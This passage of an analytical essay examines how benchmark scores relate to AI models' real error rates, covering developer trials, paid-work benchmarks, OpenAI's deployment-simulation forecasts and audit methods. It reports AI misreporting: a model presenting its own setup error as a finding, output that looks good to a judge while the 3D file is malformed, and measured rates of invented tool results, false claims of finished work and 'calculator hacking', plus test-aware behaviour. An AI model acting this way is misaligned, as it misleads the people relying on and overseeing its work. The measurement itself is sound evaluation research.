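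METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this problem worse. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

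The two trials suggest that experienced developers did eventually benefit from the improvements measured by coding benchmarks, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The first trial is good evidence that developers can lose time using a model with a respectable score. Neither trial tests whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because the developers chose their own tools and the researchers didn't compare models. Both trials also measured how long the work took, which depends on the developer's habits and the time spent checking as well as on the model's errors.

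Asking developers how much time they save is a poor substitute. In a survey by METR (2026), METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong participants in the first trial had been. METR (2026) also had a judge model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

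### Two tests of paid work

The two best-known benchmarks of paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, give very different results. OpenAI built GDPval from the work of professionals in nine large sectors of the US economy. In one task, described by The Decoder, a mechanical engineer has to design a test bench for a cable-winding system and deliver a 3D model and a presentation. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had completed for clients.

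| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations | 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and presentations | 3D models, video, audio, designs, reports and code |
| What the judge sees | Two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by an expert | The model's work next to the professional's, which serves as the reference |
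| What counts as success | The expert judge prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | The work is at least as good as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| GPT-5.2's score | 74.9% | 2.5% |

The details of the two designs come from Epoch AI and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The GDPval score is the one Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) cite in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*.

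Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of task. Half of the freelance projects took a professional at least 11.5 hours, and many require a model to operate design or video software and look at the result. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of amateur quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, though a project could have more than one fault. Many of these faults have little to do with reasoning, so a low score on the index is weak evidence that a model reasons badly.

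GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also differ in scoring. GDPval measures preference between a model's work and an expert's, so a score of 50% means the model is roughly at expert level, not that half its work failed. If two equally good experts competed and a fifth of the comparisons were ties, each would win or tie 60% of the time. Poor work can also win if the expert's is worse. The Remote Labor Index also requires that the client be able to use the result.

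Context is a less likely explanation for the gap, because both tests supply a written brief and the necessary files. Neither requires the model to find out what a client wants, and the index excludes projects that involve talking to the client. Both could overstate success in an office where people give vague instructions. Judging GDPval's outputs by the freelance standard would help separate the effect of the scoring from that of the tasks.

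Rankings based on GDPval can leave out the success rate. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* rates models using Elo, the system used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, and Muse Wonder Full is second with 1,857. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. A buyer can conclude that the two models are about equally good at these tasks, but can't tell how often either produces work fit to send to a client.

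### Rising scores and an overgenerous judge

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These are 38, 20 and 15 projects out of 240, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

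Some of the rise is due to larger budgets and an added review step rather than to better models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticized each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. The newer setup is closer to how a company would use the agents.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an agent that opens and inspects the files. It adjusted this judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of about 3%. On newer models, the judge was more lenient than people were, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects compared with 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's compared with 8.3%. Its ranking of all the models still correlated closely with the human ranking (0.90). The automatic judge would therefore have been fairly useful for choosing a model,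 but using it to estimate the failure rates of these newer models would have meant expecting two to three times as many usable results as people found.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can be fooled. The client wanted a bathroom redesign with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

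### When most of the work is right

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do, such as designing charts and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

The two results are compatible because work is ready only when it meets all of its requirements. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each with a probability of 65%, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. That would rise to 60% of the time at 95% per requirement, and to 90% at 99%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows why steady gains on a benchmark can bring little benefit for a long time and then a lot at once.

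Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, a clear case of a benchmark gain carrying over to real use. Because the remaining tasks are the ones models still fail, the average of 65% understates how well they do on Epoch's work as a whole.

Some of the errors were failures of reasoning. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

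The size of an error can matter as much as its frequency. Perrett and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Codex write 20 separate programs for a 2016 statistics competition in which teams of researchers estimated the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three programs did not run. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranking human teams, and none matched the best. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would count as large. An analyst would notice errors that large at once, but could more easily overlook those of another program, whose typical error was about three standard deviations. A benchmark that only counts passes and failures treats all of these errors alike. The study tested one model on one task, so it doesn't provide a failure rate for statistical work in general.

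### Answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because it cited sources badly.

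Yet Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, ranked Gemini first. They sorted everyday uses of chatbots into six groups, including finding information, and compared models on the benchmarks that best matched four of them. The benchmarks and the journalists measured different things, so the ranking could be right for those benchmarks and still mislead someone who wanted a news summary with reliable sources.

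The journalists also assessed finished products, whose answers depend on web search as well as on the model. A chatbot that doesn't search may repeat facts that have become outdated since its model was trained, and better reasoning won't necessarily prevent this. Asking the same model the same questions with search on and off would show how much of the failure rate comes from search.

The relevant failure rate in the news study also depends on what the reader needs. Problems with sources affected 31% of answers, which may matter most to readers who click through to the original article. Major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% and may matter most to people who read only the chatbot's answer.

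## Estimating the error rate of one deployment before release

No published score gives a model's failure rate for one company's use. Whoever approves that use can estimate the rate in three stages: adjust benchmark results to the company's mix of tasks, run the model on past requests, and release it to a few users while checking samples of its work. Each stage costs more than the last but involves less guesswork.

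### Adjusting a score to the real mix of tasks

Suppose a model fails 1% of a benchmark's easy items, 5% of its medium items and 30% of its hard ones, and the company's work contains more hard tasks than the benchmark does.

| Difficulty | Failure rate | Share of benchmark | Share of company's work | Errors in 10,000 company tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 70% | 30% | 30 |
| Medium | 5% | 20% | 40% | 200 |
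| Hard | 30% | 10% | 30% | 900 |

The benchmark's overall failure rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.7%. For the company's work it is 0.3 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 11.3%, even though the model's failure rate on each kind of task is the same. If people review all the output and catch 80% of the errors, 2.3% of tasks, or about 226 in 10,000, will still contain an error.

Tasks can be grouped by features other than difficulty, as long as failure rates differ between the groups. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) studies how often multi-step procedures fix or spoil a model's answers. On new tasks, predictions from a single overall rate were off by 10 to 17 percentage points, and weighting by task group reduced the error to 2 to 3 points. In another test, weighting by question length changed the prediction by only about half a point.

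A company can find its mix of tasks by sorting a random sample of recent requests. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that built its own benchmark from such requests and used a language model to sort them. For every type of task, the model's labels matched those agreed on by human annotators in at least 90.6% of cases. In a second batch from a different period, no type's share differed by more than three percentage points. In the example above, a shift of three points from easy to hard tasks would raise the failure rate by 0.9 points.

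Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a theoretical reason why unweighted averages can understate the errors that users meet. In the model, an AI system is reliable near the things it has learned and less reliable in the gaps between them, and more questions fall into the wide gaps. The gaps are like the spans of a bridge on which longer spans are more dangerous. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the way on the longer spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports would halve every span, but people would still spend 80% of the way on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist as average scores improve.

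The argument applies to a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight. A random sample of real requests does not have this bias. A benchmark of questions chosen because models fail them, such as Humanity's Last Exam, is biased in the opposite direction.

### What can make the adjusted figure wrong

The weakest assumption is that the model will fail the company's hard tasks as often as it fails the benchmark's hard items. The company's tasks may be hard for other reasons, such as a vague request or a missing file. If the model fails 45% of the hard tasks instead of 30%, the overall error rate is 15.8%.

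Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when it gives more weight to a small group of items. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, the 100 hard ones would account for 9 of the 11.3 points in the estimated error rate. The margin of error would grow from about 1.2 points for the benchmark's own mix to 3 points for the company's.

The estimate that 226 errors in 10,000 tasks remain after review is based on people catching 80% of errors of every kind, but hard tasks are often hard to check. If reviewers catch 95% of the errors in easy and medium tasks and 60% of those in hard ones, about 370 errors remain. A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding known errors to the answers they review. It should also count how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one, which is not included in the calculation.

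If reviewers read only the hard tasks and catch 80% of the errors there, they remove 720 of the 1,130 errors with 30% of the reading needed to review every task. This works only if the company can identify the hard tasks before it knows which ones the model got wrong.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Using recorded requests removes the need to guess how benchmark items relate to the job. It also avoids the problem that models may behave differently in purpose-built tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in agent safety tests and in similar real situations. All six succeeded less often in the tests, so a test can overstate failure as well as understate it. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success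 rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

The largest study of replayed conversations comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT's reasoning models would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

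1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a judge model check every reply for a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

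The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the results don't cover much of what companies do with these models.

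The study counts misbehaviour, only some of which is reasoning error. Eleven of its 20 categories cover forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech. The other nine include misstating a tool's results, claiming to have finished work that isn't finished, and presenting uncertain information as certain. Bad reasoning can cause some of these, but an arithmetic error that involved no deception would not count.

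OpenAI was also studying its own product with private data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main analysis. The same judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, produced both the forecasts and the rates after release. The study therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict its judge's verdicts, and both sets of figures would leave out any misbehaviour that the judge always misses.

### How good the forecasts were

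OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and actual rates for 20 categories in each of three releases, or 60 forecasts in total. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

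The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because some of these behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that roughly reproduces those differences will correlate strongly with the actual rates. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

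Predicting how a rate will change between releases is a harder test. For nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's existing sets of hard prompts, which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures in either model and so could not show a change. Without that category, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the hard prompts in seven.

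Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous release's rate would hold. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The table gives five of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

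| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that isn't finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

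In the first row, the simulation predicted a threefold increase that anyone relying on the old rate would have missed. In the last, it predicted a fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low, while the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. (In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search.) A buyer replacing one version of a model with the next should therefore look at both figures and investigate when they disagree. For someone introducing a model for the first time, no earlier rate exists, so the simulation is more useful.

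The test also did not go as the researchers had planned. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before anyone had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes in the comparison figures. Correcting these made the simulation look worse against both alternatives. It still beat the hard prompts on average, but Williams and colleagues no longer treat that result as confirmed.

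### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users of the new model ask for different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The requests matched the real ones, so any difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulation. They measured the effect of changed requests by comparing this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations.

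Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between ChatGPT's software and the software they used to generate the replies, and say they have since fixed it. A forecast for a later release would show whether the fix worked. OpenAI still uses the method, and *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

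Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change live systems, so an unreleased agent using them could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools when they simulated about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge model shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the imitating model the record of the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

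Realistic requests also made the simulation hard to recognize as a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. It classified nearly all sessions from conventional benchmarks as tests.

The method would have two limits even if the simulation were perfect. It covers only the next reply, not the rest of the conversation, although simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts in early experiments. OpenAI also doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so a failure that rare with grave consequences needs tests that look for it directly.

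### Using public conversations instead

Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each new model. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

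Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report the spread of the errors in a slightly larger set of models. Covering 95% of the forecasts requires a margin of a factor of 11 in either direction. If the estimate from WildChat is that a model misbehaves once in 1,000 replies, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 11,000 to one in 90. Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with tools and long tasks as in the rest. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

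Public conversations allow comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI judge found something wrong with their replies. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could share the bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

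### Replaying a company's own requests

A company can use the same method to estimate how often a model gives wrong answers, with people who know the work as the judges. It takes a random sample of requests that its staff have already handled, has the model answer them, and has the judges mark the answers. It needs far fewer requests than OpenAI did, because none of the behaviours in the table above occurred in more than one reply in 300, whereas a few hundred requests are enough to show a failure rate near 11% clearly.

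Marking the model's answers is the difficult part, because records of past work don't always include the right answer. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this problem in the company's use of a language model to reduce false alarms about passwords and keys left in code. Developers had closed many earlier alerts, but not necessarily because the alerts were false. They may have replaced the key, accepted the risk or just wanted to get on with the job. GitHub therefore advises having people check the labels of important or ambiguous cases.

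GitHub also advises against tidying the requests. In real code, a harmless value with a suspicious name may appear next to the one the model has to judge. The model sometimes gave a plausible explanation of the wrong value, and a test set with one candidate per example would not have revealed this.

### Setting a threshold by the cost of an error

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what an error costs. Suppose that having the model do a task saves a company $5, an error that gets through costs $50, and reviewing a task costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. The table applies these figures to the earlier example.

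| Tasks | Failure rate | Gain per task without review | Gain per task with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | $4.50 | $3.90 |
| Medium | 5% | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| Hard | 30% | −$10.00 | $1.00 |
| Company's mix | 11.3% | −$0.65 | $2.87 |

Without review, the model pays for itself if it fails on fewer than 10% of tasks ($5 / $50). Deploying it this way would look profitable at the benchmark's 4.7% failure rate but would lose money at the adjusted 11.3%. Review is worth its cost at any failure rate above 2.5%, because the errors it catches would then cost more than $1 per task (0.8 × 2.5% × $50 = $1). The best policy here is to review only the medium and hard tasks, for an average gain of $3.05.

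Gans's model has a similar threshold. Users who can't tell where an AI model is reliable should adopt it only if its expected error is small enough, given its benefit over the alternative and the harm errors cause. If they can tell, they may gain by using it only where it is reliable, even if using it for everything would bring a loss.

The average cost of an error may not reveal rare but very expensive ones. If one error in 100 costs $5,000 instead of $50, the average almost doubles, and the highest acceptable failure rate without review falls from 10% to 5%. Where no sum of money would make up for an error, as with some medical decisions, a fixed limit works better. For its alerts, GitHub tried to remove as many false alarms as possible but rejected any version that missed more real passwords and keys than a limit set in advance. The system eventually removed 95% of the false alarms in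 the test data within that limit. GitHub took this as a reason to start a controlled trial with real users, not as a prediction of the rate in use.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes limits on failures per 1,000 requests: one for decisions about credit or medical urgency, five for customer-facing services, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three failures and a minor one as half. These are rules of thumb from a single independent researcher, and the consequences of an error vary widely within each group. In the example, the error rate left after full review is 2.3%, or 23 per 1,000. If each error counted once, this would slightly exceed the limit for internal tools, even though the company would gain $2.87 per task.

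### Releasing to a few users and auditing samples

A limited release shows whether people check the model's answers, how they react to them, and what they start asking for once they have the tool, which recorded requests can't show. Volunteers may differ from other users in what they ask for and how patient they are, so it is better to choose the first users at random.

Estimating the error rate requires checking a sample of the output for errors. A random sample gives a direct estimate but wastes effort when most of the output is correct. The alternative is to check more of the risky cases and then reweight the results to correct for oversampling them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) did this for translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of language models checked 3,000 items, including the 500 that looked riskiest,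 and found major errors in 6.9% of them. Weighting each risk group by its size in the whole collection lowered the estimate to 2.9%.

Based on the same figures, checking only the cases that look risky would miss most of the major errors. Of the 500 items that looked riskiest, 28%, or about 140, had a major error. The estimated total for the collection was 1,363, so about nine in ten major errors were in items that looked safer. These figures rely on the panel's labels, not on human translators. GitHub's automatic judge handles the clear, low-risk cases and sends the doubtful and high-impact ones to people, who also check a sample of the cases the judge was confident about. An agent's own confidence is not enough to decide which cases people should read, because agents often can't tell their failures from their successes.

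Auditors miss errors too. If they catch 80%, a true failure rate of 11.3% will look like 9%.

When an audit finds a different error rate from the forecast, the company should check the mix of tasks before concluding that the model performs worse than it did in testing. Suppose auditors find errors in 50 of 300 tasks, or 16.7%, when the forecast was 11.3%. If the sample is 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard, the failure rates from testing would also give 16.7%, so users brought harder tasks than expected. If the mix is as expected, the model is failing at least one kind of task more often than it did in testing.

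### Drift, and errors that no metric registers

The failure rate can change after release even if the model does not. As people come to trust a tool, they may give it harder work. If hard tasks grow from 30% to 40% of the company's requests, with fewer easy ones, the failure rate rises from 11.3% to 14.2%. The company can detect this shift by sorting its requests by type every month, without marking any answers.

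Rates can also change within weeks. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the standing instructions during that time may explain part of this variation. The researchers suggest forecasting from the most recent conversations. Because rates vary this much, a low rate in a single week is weak evidence for an audit.

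Sometimes the model changes without notice. Bajaj writes that developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 noticed that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in another style, although nobody had announced an update. No monitoring system had raised an alarm, and the news spread through forums about a week after the change began. A company could detect such a change by regularly rerunning a fixed set of its own requests.

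Many systems track response times, error messages and complaints, but a fluent wrong answer may affect none of these. In a case that Bajaj cites, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a tribunal held it liable. Nothing in the system compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's rules.

Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check, often weeks or months later. This percentage can't be used to estimate how many errors go unnoticed in general, because errors caught at once rarely become public and errors nobody discovers can't be in the collection. But the silent incidents show why a limit on failures has to apply to the rate found by audits. A company that counts only reported failures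 could stay within its limit only because nobody has noticed the rest.
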